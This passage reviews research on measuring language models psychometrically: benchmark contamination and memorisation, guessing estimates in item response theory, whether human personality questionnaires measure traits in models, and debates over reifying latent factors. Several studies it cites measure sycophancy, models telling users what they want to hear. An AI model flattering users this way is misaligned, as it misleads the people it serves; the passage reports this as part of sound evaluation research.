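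*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports an equally ambiguous result. A reasoning model solved 58.5 per cent of AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, but only 36.7 per cent of those from 2025, which appeared after its training data ended. The researchers attribute the drop to harder problems, because the model finished its reasoning less often on the new ones and was always right when it did finish. But remembering an answer could also help a model finish, so the pattern doesn't rule out memorisation.

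Researchers can also compare a model's scores on familiar tasks with its scores on altered versions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports this comparison for 89 programming tasks whose requirements or starting code had been changed. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent. Some of the altered tasks may be harder, which could explain part of the drop.

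Seeing the questions in advance changes how models rank only if some models gain more from it than others. Xiao and Cheng compared the scores of 47 public models, none newer than the Llama-3 generation, on original and paraphrased items from four benchmarks. The two rankings correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. They checked the method on models deliberately trained on test items, which scored 19 points higher on average on the original wording. Among the public models, only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed an unusual advantage on the original items over both paraphrases and newly written items.

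This is good evidence that contamination hardly changed the ranking of those models. But the method compares each public model with the others, so it can't distinguish equal contamination of all models from no contamination. The claim in the paper's title that contamination inflates scores therefore depends on earlier research. The ranking of newer models may also be less reliable, since ERNIE recited much more than its competitors.

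### Does a high guessing estimate reveal contamination?

Because memorisation resembles guessing, an analyst might look for leaked items among those with a high guessing floor. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to fit a four-parameter model to the answers of 12 language models on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. They found unusually high guessing floors for many items and interpreted these as a sign of possible contamination. In their introduction, they go further and list contamination of numerous items as a finding, although they didn't check for it in any other way.

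ARC-C (the harder part of ARC), HellaSwag and MMLU had the highest average guessing estimates. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because all three are multiple-choice tests. If weak models can rule out two of four options without knowing the answer, and guess between the other two, the guessing estimate would be 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if a third of the weak models had memorised the item and the rest guessed among all four options, so the estimate alone is not enough to distinguish memorisation from elimination.

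Models can also pick up clues from how options are written. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested leading models by asking them to supply a missing answer option, a common test for memorisation. The models sometimes succeeded even on completely new questions, perhaps because the other options followed a pattern.

The same three benchmarks were also the easiest of the 11. When even weak models solve an item, we can't tell from the data whether it has a high guessing floor or is just easy. Zhou and colleagues deliberately included only four weak models, so lucky guesses can also make the floor look high. If four models guess independently among four options, at least three will be right on about 5 per cent of items. On MMLU, that would be roughly 700 items with an apparent floor of 75 per cent or more.

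The recitation results don't match the guessing estimates either. None of the four base models recited any HellaSwag items, but all of them recited some of HumanEval, which had a lower average guessing estimate. These models are newer than the ones used for the guessing estimates, so the comparison is only suggestive. A high guessing estimate is a reason to inspect an item, but weak evidence of contamination.

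### Why a good fit doesn't rule out contamination

If every AI model has memorised the same items, they all answer those items correctly. The statistical model then assigns the items a very low difficulty and fits perfectly, so no residual correlations or reversals reveal the memorisation. Zimmermann and colleagues describe a similar limit in human testing, where detection becomes harder again once nearly everyone has seen the questions.

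Contamination can make an item look better by raising its estimated discrimination. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. Models with an ability of 0 have never seen it and solve it half the time. Half the models with an ability of 1 have memorised it, which raises the group's success rate from 73 to 87 per cent. A 2PL fitted to these two groups gives a discrimination of about 1.9. In the HAM-Nat simulation, leaked items discriminated less, partly because weaker applicants were more likely to have seen them. Newer, more able AI models may have had more exposure than weaker ones, so selecting items for high discrimination could favour leaked items.

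### What new questions can establish

A model can't have memorised a question written after its training ended, so a high score on such questions is good evidence that it can solve problems of that kind. If the old and new questions are equally hard, the gap between the model's scores on them measures how much memorisation inflated its score on the old ones.

New questions may still resemble old ones. Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems online. Private questions aren't published, but evaluators usually have to send them to a company's servers to test a closed model. Zhang and colleagues kept some GSM1k problems in reserve in case the rest leaked this way.

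New questions can also be faulty. When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but it later estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken.

Under item response theory, new items also have to be linked to the old ability scale before they can measure ability on it. This requires either old items that haven't leaked or models that have never seen the old items. Such models tend to be old and weak. Xiao and Cheng found only a handful among 69 models in the HELM collection, and the abilities of these few didn't overlap with those of the exposed models. Results from such models are little help in estimating how hard the old items would be for a strong model that hadn't seen them.

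## Do questionnaires written for people measure a trait in a model?

Personality questionnaires consist of statements such as "I worry about things", which the respondent rates, often from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). There are no right answers to memorise. Many measure the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and other negative emotions). Researchers have given these questionnaires to language models and treated the scores as personality profiles, which assumes that a score means the same thing for a model as for a person.

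### How psychologists validate a questionnaire

Psychologists write several items for each trait and expect people's answers to them to correlate. They word some items in reverse, so that agreement indicates less of the trait, as with "I keep my cool" for neuroticism. If answers run from 1 to 5, the analyst subtracts each answer to a reverse-worded item from 6 before adding up the answers, which turns a 2 into a 4.

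Factor analysis shows whether the items group as intended. An exploratory analysis derives the groups from the data, while a confirmatory one tests how well the data fit groups the analyst specified in advance. Psychologists also estimate reliability, usually with Cronbach's alpha. For k items with an average correlation of r, standardised alpha is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), so ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 give 0.81. A value of 0.7 is usually acceptable.

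Alpha can be high whatever the items measure, so psychologists also check whether scores predict behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that even in people, broad traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with a specific behaviour. It would be unfair to expect much higher correlations in models.

### What has to stay the same between groups

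Comparing people with models requires measurement invariance. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, give a simplified form of William Meredith's 1993 definition:

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

Here x stands for the answers, w for the trait level, v for the group and F for the distribution of answers. At a given trait level, F must not depend on the group.

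Weaker forms of invariance assume that each answer is the sum of an intercept, the trait multiplied by a loading, and error. If the loadings are equal, a one-unit rise in the trait changes the average answer by the same amount in both groups. Comparing group averages requires equal intercepts too, so that respondents with the same trait level give the same answer on average. Suppose "I feel comfortable around people" has a loading of 0.8 in both groups, but an intercept of 3 for people and 3.5 for models. Judged by this item, a model would seem about 0.6 units more extraverted than an equally extraverted person. Before testing either form, the analyst has to establish that the same items group together in both populations.

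### A constant answer looks like an average person

A respondent who ignores the statements can still get an ordinary score. The table shows five respondents to an extraversion questionnaire with equal numbers of normal and reverse-worded items. The averages are for the answers before recoding.

| Respondent | Normal items | Reverse-worded items | Extraversion score | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
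| Sociable person | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Average person | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Shy person | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Model that always answers 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Model that always answers 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

Both models look like the average person. The last two columns separate the trait from response bias, which is the tendency to favour one end of the scale whatever the item says. If F and R are the average answers on normal and reverse-worded items, the trait score is 3 + (F − R) / 2 and the bias is (F + R) / 2 − 3.

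In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, with each item in a fresh session, and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. Five of the models gave the same answer to all 300 items. The neuroticism scale has 33 normal and 27 reverse-worded items, so a model that always gives the same answer will score between 2.8 and 3.2, whichever answer that is.

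Among people, the averages on normal and reverse-worded neuroticism items correlated at −0.82, as expected if people who agree that they worry also deny keeping their cool. Among models, the correlation was +0.68. If the two averages have equal variance, bias accounts for (1 + correlation) / 2 of the variance, or 9 per cent for people and 84 per cent for models. Across all five traits, Meyer and colleagues report 9 to 16 per cent for people and 81 to 90 per cent for models.

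These shares describe differences between respondents. If developers train all their models towards a similar personality, the models will vary little in the trait, and even a modest bias will account for most of the remaining variance. But the bias was larger in absolute terms in many models than in people. It was smaller in the ten proprietary models, so the evidence is weaker for the most capable models. Their bias matched the typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

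Response bias can also make a questionnaire look reliable. Suppose each model in a sample gives the same answer to every item, but different models give different answers. On ten normally worded items, every pair of items will correlate perfectly. If five of the ten are reverse-worded, the average correlation between items after recoding will be −0.11. Across 29 scales and tasks, including measures of risk-taking, Meyer and colleagues found that the proportion of items on which trait and bias favor opposite answers almost entirely predicted how reliable the models' answers appeared.

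### Do the same items group together?

Sühr and colleagues had already found this pattern in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, using a 50-item questionnaire that about a million people had answered online. The models tended to agree both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. On the bias scale above, GPT-4 scored about 0.3 and the other two about 0.75. GPT-4's bias exceeded that of 89 per cent of people, which isn't extreme enough to be statistically significant.

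Each model also answered another Big Five questionnaire as 100 fictional people, each described in a few sentences, to provide enough variation for factor analysis. The table compares the results with human data. The fit is for a confirmatory factor analysis in which each trait has three narrower parts. The usual standard for fit is 0.95.

| Respondents | Cronbach's alpha | Fit (CFI) |
|---|---|---|
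| People | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.39 |

Two of the models had a higher alpha than people, although the intended structure fitted these models' answers far worse than people's. None of the models reproduced the five groups of items found in people. Because the models didn't meet this first requirement, the researchers couldn't test for equal loadings or intercepts.

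*Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared questionnaire answers from 365 people with about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models. One questionnaire measured six broad personality traits, and the other measured dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. On the broad personality questionnaire, the human answers largely grouped by trait, as intended. The answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 formed mostly arbitrary factors, and the first factor in both consisted almost entirely of reverse-worded items. GPT-4 Turbo answered some items identically every time, which ruled out factor analysis.

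The average scores alone would have been misleading. GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, but its cruelty scores correlated positively with its scores on honesty and humility (0.40), whereas the correlation in people was negative (−0.33). GPT-4's correlation was also negative (−0.22), which could have been mistaken for evidence that the questionnaires were valid if Peereboom and colleagues had not examined the individual items.

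However, this design can't show that models lack these traits, because a factor can distinguish models from one another without appearing in one model's repeated answers. Meyer and colleagues' analysis of differences between models is a more direct test.

Newer models can imitate the structure of human answers better when they answer as particular people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b reproduced the human grouping of Big Five items when given people's demographic details. DeepSeek V4-Flash did so after one reverse-worded item was removed. These results show how well a model simulates differences between people, not whether models themselves differ in personality.

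### Which answers are stable?

Another test is to reword and reorder the questions. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, AAAI 2026) did this with 25 open-source models and collected more than 2 million answers. Its framework, PERSIST, used 250 question orders and 100 paraphrases of each question, with and without the earlier questions in the conversation. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale.

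A standard deviation of 0.3 is fairly small. A model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 5 the tenth time has this standard deviation, and averaging ten items would reduce it to about 0.1 if the answers to different items varied independently. Larger models were more consistent. Keeping the earlier questions in the conversation made answers more variable in models below 50 billion parameters but less variable in the four larger models tested.

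Tosato and colleagues also found that reasoning before answering usually increased the variation. Rewriting the items to suit language models, for example by replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", didn't reduce the variation, so references to human life can't be the only cause.

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) similarly found that single answers are noisy but averages reflect something that differs reliably between models. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects from empathy to religion. Three items appeared twice with identical prompts, and the models gave exactly the same answer both times in only 70.5 per cent of cases. Another 35 items appeared in two different questionnaires with the same response scale. The models' averages over those items correlated at 0.915 between the two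 appearances.

A model's questionnaire profile can identify it. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires five times each in Chinese and English. Answers varied much less between runs of the same model than between models. The models also differed in how often they failed to answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave no valid answer to 38 per cent of items, compared with 2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Shao and colleagues treat these profiles as response signatures and don't claim that they reveal human-like traits.

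### What the common dimension appears to be

In the data from Plisiecki and colleagues, one component accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance in scores on the 45 questionnaires. Questionnaires on empathy, mindfulness and emotional difficulties are meant to measure different things, but they all correlated with this component at above 0.9 in absolute value. The researchers think the component partly reflects how readily a model claims to have experiences such as feelings, bodily sensations and inner speech.

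Part of the evidence is that models disagreed much less when told to answer as a typical human. A score that gave most weight to the items where disagreement fell furthest had a correlation of 0.864 with the component, though both came from the same answers. Three psychology students also rated 289 items without seeing the models' responses. Items about inner life tended to correlate positively with the component, and items that would make a respondent look good tended to correlate negatively. Six rated properties together explained only 22 per cent of the differences between items, so the interpretation is far from complete.

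The direction of the response scales may also have affected the result. Seven of the ten items that correlate most negatively with the component come from one questionnaire, the BIS/BAS scales, whose standard form runs from 1 for "very true" to 4 for "very false". If the study used that order, models high on the component tended to agree with these items, which include statements about worry and being hurt by criticism. The component would then be closer to a general readiness to agree with statements about oneself than to a simple preference for high numbers, which would have produced positive correlations on these items.

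### Do the scores predict behaviour?

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, compared questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality with what 17 models did in related tasks:

- For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for 24 men and 24 women, and the researchers counted stereotyped words.
- For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to people who differed only in race, and the researchers compared how prosperous the neighbourhoods were.
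- For morality, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas.

The questionnaires passed some conventional checks. For most models, rewording the items changed no more answers than it did for people. As theory predicts, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47. But reversing the order of the answer options changed many answers, and only 19 per cent of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers on the sexism scale stayed the same.

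The scores did not predict behaviour on the tasks. Correlations were weakly positive at best, and negative for sexism and racism. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but wrote letters for women full of words such as "warm" and "generous". The exact correlations are uncertain because the comparison included only 16 models and one task per questionnaire. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women trigger safety training that a request for a letter doesn't. The same training could explain the correlation between the sexism and racism scores, if some models have learned more thoroughly than others to reject offensive statements.

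Other studies found a similar gap between how models describe themselves and how they behave. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour across nine measures, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The average behaviour of other models was a much better predictor, at 0.53. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a gap even with a questionnaire designed for models.

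More specific questions can predict behaviour better. Kocielnik and colleagues asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards a particular behaviour, then tested that behaviour later in the same conversation. They did this under about 54 combinations of settings and questions per model, and calculated the correlation between answers and behaviour separately for each model.

| Task | Specific questions | Best Big Five trait |
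|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | at most 0.07 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | at most 0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | at most 0.07 |

For the specific questions, the average correlation between stated intentions and behavior was 0.40, close to the 0.47 typical of people. On a fourth task, a test of implicit bias, the correlation was −0.59, meaning that models gave more stereotyped answers under the conditions where they had stated a stronger intention to avoid bias.

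Some of this success probably comes from the earlier answers remaining in the prompt. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the link between answers and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy but remained for honesty and implicit bias. Specific questions can therefore predict some later behaviour, but a user would have to check this separately for each behaviour and model.

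### A stable style is not yet a trait

A response style is a consistent way of answering, such as agreeing with most statements, choosing high numbers or giving the most socially acceptable option. It can produce high reliability, a strong common factor and a recognisable profile even if the model lacks the trait the questionnaire is meant to measure. The correlation of 0.915 between repeated averages therefore shows that models differ consistently, but not whether they differ in the trait or in response style.

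Neuroticism should make a respondent agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", and it should also affect behaviour outside the questionnaire. In the data from Meyer and colleagues, differences between models mostly don't follow this pattern of answers, and Big Five scores did not predict any of the behaviours that Kocielnik and colleagues tested. These results are evidence against reading the scores as human traits, even if it makes sense to look for such traits in a model.

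A stable answering style may still be worth measuring. If a developer gives two versions of a model the same questionnaire and their scores differ, the new version answers such questions differently. To find out whether it also flatters users more, the developer would have to test it in conversations where it could flatter them.

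## Does a factor that fits the data show that the model has a trait?

Reification means treating a statistical summary of answers as a real thing inside the respondent that causes those answers. A researcher may do this by reading a model's questionnaire score as a tendency to worry, or a general factor in benchmark scores as the intelligence that produces those scores. Psychologists have long argued about whether the general factor in human test scores involves the same mistake.

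### The dispute over human intelligence

The best-known accusation comes from Stephen Jay Gould's book *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). Gould objected to treating intelligence, a vague and socially defined concept, as a thing that has a place in the brain and can be reduced to a single number that ranks everybody. He aimed much of his criticism at factor analysis. *The Mismeasure of Man (commentary by J.B. Carroll)* (1995) quotes the argument at length and rejects it.

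Gould's technical point was that more than one set of factors can fit the same correlations. Suppose two verbal tests correlate at 0.65 with each other, two mathematics tests do the same, and each verbal test correlates at 0.33 with each mathematics test. Both sets of loadings below reproduce these correlations, apart from rounding. The factors within each set are uncorrelated.

| Tests | Set A, factor 1 | Set A, factor 2 | Set B, factor 1 | Set B, factor 2 |
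|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | −0.40 | 0.21 | 0.78 |

Set A has a factor that looks like general intelligence, or g. Set B has a mainly verbal factor and a mainly mathematical one, and neither is strongly linked to all four tests. Gould asked how g could be a real entity if it disappears when the analyst chooses different axes.

Carroll replied that factor analysts don't regard factors as physical things, and that any who do are wrong. He saw a factor as a source of variance, a useful abstraction like gravity or mass, and considered whether it causes anything a hypothesis for later research. He also denied that changing the axes gets rid of g. If the analyst lets the factors in the example correlate, they represent verbal and mathematical ability, with loadings of 0.81 and a correlation of 0.51. A more general factor can account for that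 correlation.

Gould and Carroll agree on more than their tone suggests. Gould pointed out that either inherited advantages or good schooling would produce g, and Carroll accepted that factor analysis can't tell them apart. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity that would explain it. Carroll's reply defends psychometric g, while Gould's criticism is strongest against anyone who infers psychological g from correlations alone.

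### Three views of a latent variable

In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom and colleagues ask what the latent variable θ stands for. A realist thinks that it exists whether or not anyone measures it and that it causes the answers. A constructivist regards it as a useful summary that people invented. An operationalist regards it as only a weighted total of the answers.

Some measures are clearly totals. For example, researchers calculate socioeconomic status from income, education and neighbourhood, and a pay rise increases a person's status, not the other way round. Psychometricians call such a measure formative because its components determine it. They call a measure reflective if a latent variable determines the answers, as IRT normally assumes.

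An overall benchmark score is formative, meaning that the questions included define it. *Position* points out that MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. A gain of 10 percentage points in law therefore raises the total by about 1.3 points, while the same gain in chemistry raises it by 0.2. The law gain has about six times the effect because there are more law questions, which is not evidence that the law training improved the model's general intelligence six times as much.

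Principal components are formative too, as Borsboom (2006) explains, because the test scores determine the component score. Krakauer defines an AI model's general factor this way, using five benchmarks, and scales it from 0 for Llama 2 70B Chat to 100 for o1-preview. It would therefore be circular to say that o1-preview did well on those benchmarks because it scores high on this scale.

Borsboom and colleagues argue that operationalism can't account for IRT as a whole. If θ were only a total score, a test with items a and b would measure something different from a test with items b and c, and adaptive tests couldn't be used to compare respondents who had answered different items. Estimation also assumes that there is a true value, which the estimate can differ from. They conclude that psychometricians who use these models are committed to realism.

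That conclusion is about consistency and is not evidence that any particular θ exists. The argument is also weaker for benchmarks than for intelligence tests. A 100-question test can estimate the score a model would get on all 14,000 MMLU questions, and the estimate can be wrong even though the full score is only a total. So an evaluator who wants only the full score does not need to assume a hidden cause.

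### Different causes, the same correlations

A realist can't establish that θ exists by showing that the statistical model fits the data. Borsboom and colleagues cite a demonstration by Wood in which people tossed coins and each toss counted as an answer. The results fit the Rasch model perfectly, because every toss has an independent 50 per cent chance of heads, which is what the model predicts if everyone has the same ability and all items are equally difficult.

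Correlations also can't show whether a trait is a matter of degree. Six distinct types of respondent produce the same correlations as five continuous traits, so the Big Five personality traits could equally be six types. Likewise, two types produce the same correlations as one continuous trait. The earlier sample, for example, contained only two kinds of model, small and large, and still produced a strong general factor.

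Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, show that three quite different mechanisms can lead to the same answers. Suppose 40 per cent of models solve both a history item and a mathematics item, 40 per cent solve neither, 10 per cent solve only the history item and 10 per cent only the mathematics item. Each of these mechanisms would produce exactly that pattern:

- **Common cause.** Half the models have high ability and an 89 per cent chance of solving each item. The other half have an 11 per cent chance.
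- **Mutual influence.** During training, models repeatedly gain and lose both skills. A model has an 80 per cent chance of having one skill if it has the other, and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't.
- **Selection.** The skills are unrelated, and half of all models have each. But a leaderboard removes three quarters of the models that have only one of them, because they seem too specialised.

Kruis and Maris prove the equivalence for tests of any length. The central step is an identity that the mathematician Mark Kac used in physics, which can be written as

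exp(S² / 2) = ∫ exp(Sθ) φ(θ) dθ

Here S is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, and φ is the standard bell curve. The left side describes answers that reinforce one another, because S² contains the product of every pair of answers. On the right, exp(Sθ) splits into a product with one term per item, so the answers are independent once θ is fixed, as in the Rasch model. This derivation uses θ only to rewrite a sum, and nothing in the network of answers corresponds to it. Keeping each set of answers with a probability proportional to exp(S² / 2) gives the selection version.

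The proof also covers networks in which some pairs of answers are more strongly linked than others, though these may need several latent variables. *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* (Kistermann, Marsman and colleagues, 2026) reviews many connections of this kind and recommends keeping statistical models separate from theories about what produces the data. Equivalent mechanisms predict the same table of answers, so testing more respondents once on the same items can't show which mechanism produced the data.

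### The case against trait claims for AI models

Tom Sühr and four co-authors argue in *Position* that treating a model's score on a human test as a measure of a human trait is an ontological error, a mistake about what exists. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of 0 wouldn't mean it was dead.

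They argue that a test's loadings may not apply to language models, because psychologists calibrate the test on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. The trait itself may not apply either, because psychologists derived it from the behaviour of people with bodies and social lives. Models may vary in ways that have no human equivalent, and some human traits may be meaningless for them.

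*Position* also objects that comparisons between models and people seldom run much risk of failing. The psychologist Paul Meehl thought a good theory should face "grave danger" from its tests. On a personality questionnaire, even a model that ignores the statements can look like an average person, and if its scores differ from the average, the researcher can say it has a different personality. The paper draws a parallel with heat maps meant to show which parts of an image a neural network relies on. The maps looked convincing until researchers found that networks with random weights produced similar ones.

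Benchmarks can have the same problem. *Position* describes a hypothetical test called IntelliBench. Its designers say it measures general intelligence, citing as evidence that models that do well on other benchmarks also do well on it. If scores on those other benchmarks mostly reflect how much computation went into training, the correlation is evidence that IntelliBench scores do too.

In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) uses the term "measurement phantoms" for statistical patterns that researchers mistake for psychological phenomena. In one study, GPT models seemed to prefer saving more lives and to value humans above animals. When other researchers changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of these preferences reversed.

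Lin relies on a causal definition of validity, under which even a stable pattern isn't enough to show that a model has a trait. According to *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. A model may agree that it worries about the future. But Lin argues that anxiety in people presupposes experience of time, a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established that current language models have these.

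These objections justify withholding the human interpretation, but they don't show that it is false. *Position* accepts that nobody can prove that language models lack personality. The robot-arm comparison works because we know independently that the arm has no heart, but we don't know whether a model has anything that deserves to be called intelligence. It would be more accurate to call the human interpretation unsupported than to call it an "ontological error".

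The complaint that these tests carry little risk of failure also applies much more to comparing average scores than to predicting behaviour outside the questionnaire, which the Big Five scores failed to do. Confirmatory factor analysis can fail too, which *AI Cartography* counts as an advantage over principal components. But passing such a test still doesn't identify a cause, because several mechanisms can predict the same pattern.

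### How defenders can reply

One reply is that a factor can be useful even if it isn't a cause. Insurers can set premiums by postcode without believing that postcodes cause burglaries. *Position* allows for this and cites Moritz Hardt's argument that benchmarks have driven progress by ranking competing methods. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, accuracy changed but the models' ranking stayed much the same. *Position* adds that such stability depends on models having similar training data, which makes it a poor basis for comparing models with people.

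Another reply is to give the factor a more modest name. Ilić and Gignac call theirs "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has already learned. The distinction goes back to IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The psychologist Douglas Detterman objected that IBM had built Watson for that task, and proposed giving computers new intelligence tests without letting anyone add data or algorithms for those tests. By that standard, success on familiar material counts as achievement, and a system has to solve unfamiliar problems to show intelligence.

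The term "achievement" avoids suggesting that a model thinks like a person, but it doesn't settle what causes the correlations between test scores. A model that has learned a lot of history and a lot of programming may have two separate achievements. Ilić and Gignac also suggest that models may share an underlying efficiency in processing information. The correlations in their data fit this causal hypothesis no better than they fit separate skills that all improve with more training.

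Defenders can also point out that psychologists haven't established that factors cause people's test scores. Carroll noted that some regard g as a single trait and others as a composite of several. Borsboom and colleagues imagine Einstein completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, tries out rules in working memory, perhaps remembers the Fibonacci sequence, and writes 13. General intelligence isn't one of these steps, although it may still explain why he scores higher than someone else. This reply is a reason not to hold models to a stricter standard than people, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence that models have traits. Human tests have a long record of predicting people's performance at school and work, and that record doesn't show that a model's score predicts what the model will do.

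*Position* and Lin both recommend defining and validating traits for models from scratch. Lin suggests "computational analogs", which keep a concept's role in a theory but allow for a different mechanism. For example, a developer might define caution as a tendency to decline when the evidence is weak, then check whether it predicts how often the model declines in new situations. Such a trait needs no human calibration, but the developer would still have to show that a single tendency causes the different refusals.

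### What it means to have a capability

Researchers also disagree about what it means to say that a model has a capability. Jo and Wilson treat a capability as average success across wordings, which evaluators can estimate without knowing what produces the behaviour.

Kearns treats a capability as a construct, a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly. Different measures of a capability should agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with measures of other things (discriminant validity). If MATH scores correlate no better with FrontierMath, another mathematics benchmark, than with a geography quiz, there is little reason to infer a mathematical ability separate from general benchmark performance. This standard is hard to meet when there is a strong general factor, because scores on different kinds of benchmarks then correlate strongly.

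Gignac and Szodorai, whom Ilić and Gignac quote, define artificial intelligence as a system's maximal capacity to complete a novel task. Under this definition, a single failure is weaker evidence that a system lacks this capacity, because a better prompt might have led to success. A success counts for less if the model has practised the task.

A factor can meet any of these definitions and still have the wrong name. *AI Cartography* describes a study by Polo and colleagues in which a factor labelled "general knowledge" mattered eight times as much for WinoGrande's pronoun questions as for MMLU-Pro's academic questions, which makes the label doubtful.

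### Which conclusions need a real trait?

Much of the disagreement matters only for some uses of a score.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A model will probably rank high on a similar benchmark | Stable correlations among similar models |
| A short test can replace a long one | Stable correlations among similar models |
| Training that improves law scores will improve programming | A causal link between the two |
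| A model does well on many tests because of its general ability | A common cause |
| Passing a human exam implies the skills it implies in people | Evidence that the exam works the same way for models |

Suppose law and programming scores correlate at 0.7 across models. A model that is one standard deviation above average in law will then typically be 0.7 standard deviations above average in programming. But if a developer trains a model on old law exams and raises its law score by one standard deviation, the correlation doesn't show whether its programming score will rise, stay the same or fall.

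Past correlations are a reasonable guide to performance on a new task if the task resembles the old ones and the models resemble those already tested. The correlations may change for an unfamiliar kind of task or for models trained in a new way, as the correlation between MATH and MuSR did in a different set of models. If we knew that a common cause produced the correlations, we would have a reason to expect them to extend to a new task that also depends on that cause.

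Human exams are the riskiest case because people interpret the results using correlations that hold among humans. Someone who passes the bar exam usually knows that a lawyer must not cite invented cases. *Position* warns that a model's exam results can encourage misplaced trust. It mentions three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases generated by AI.

### What would support a causal reading?

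Interventions can distinguish mechanisms that correlations can't. In the history and mathematics example, suppose a developer teaches every model the history item and nothing else. Under mutual influence, further training would raise the share of models that solve the mathematics item from 50 to 80 per cent. Under a common cause or selection, that share would stay at 50 per cent. If selection produced the correlation, adding back the models that the leaderboard removed would eliminate it. If ability is the common cause, raising it in the weaker models should bring success on both items to 89 per cent without anyone teaching either item.

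For ordinary test scores, the common-cause view makes a more exact prediction. If history has a loading of 0.8 on the factor and mathematics 0.6, raising θ by half a standard deviation should raise the scores by 0.4 and 0.3 standard deviations. Training that raises only the mathematics score has changed something specific to mathematics. A match from one intervention would be weak evidence for a common cause, because broad training could improve many separate skills by similar amounts. The evidence would be more convincing if several different interventions, such as more parameters, more data and a better training method, all changed the scores in the same proportions, including scores on tests that weren't used to find the factor.

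AI researchers are better placed than psychologists to test a supposed trait by changing it. Borsboom and colleagues contrast intelligence with height. Platform shoes would let Einstein reach the same shelf as a taller person, but nobody knows how to make an equivalent change to a person's general intelligence. Developers, however, can train otherwise identical models with different amounts of data or numbers of parameters. *Position* also suggests giving all models the same extra training on a task before comparing them, so that differences in preparation matter less.

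The closest existing evidence is an experiment cited by Ilić and Gignac, in which Google trained versions of its PaLM 2 model with between 3.86 and 16.1 billion parameters and tested them on 27 benchmarks. Performance rose with size, though not linearly on every test. This is good evidence that size affects performance, but it doesn't show that size works through one general ability, because extra parameters could improve many skills separately.

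Krakauer tried to separate a statistical general factor from a mechanistic one without an intervention, by checking whether the correlations left after removing the factor were stable over time. Among four benchmarks, the correlations for four of the six pairs kept the same sign in two successive periods. Krakauer concluded that the broad division between reasoning and execution is mechanistic, but that finer links depend on which models are in the sample. For example, the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 to 0.13 in a parallel analysis of five benchmarks.

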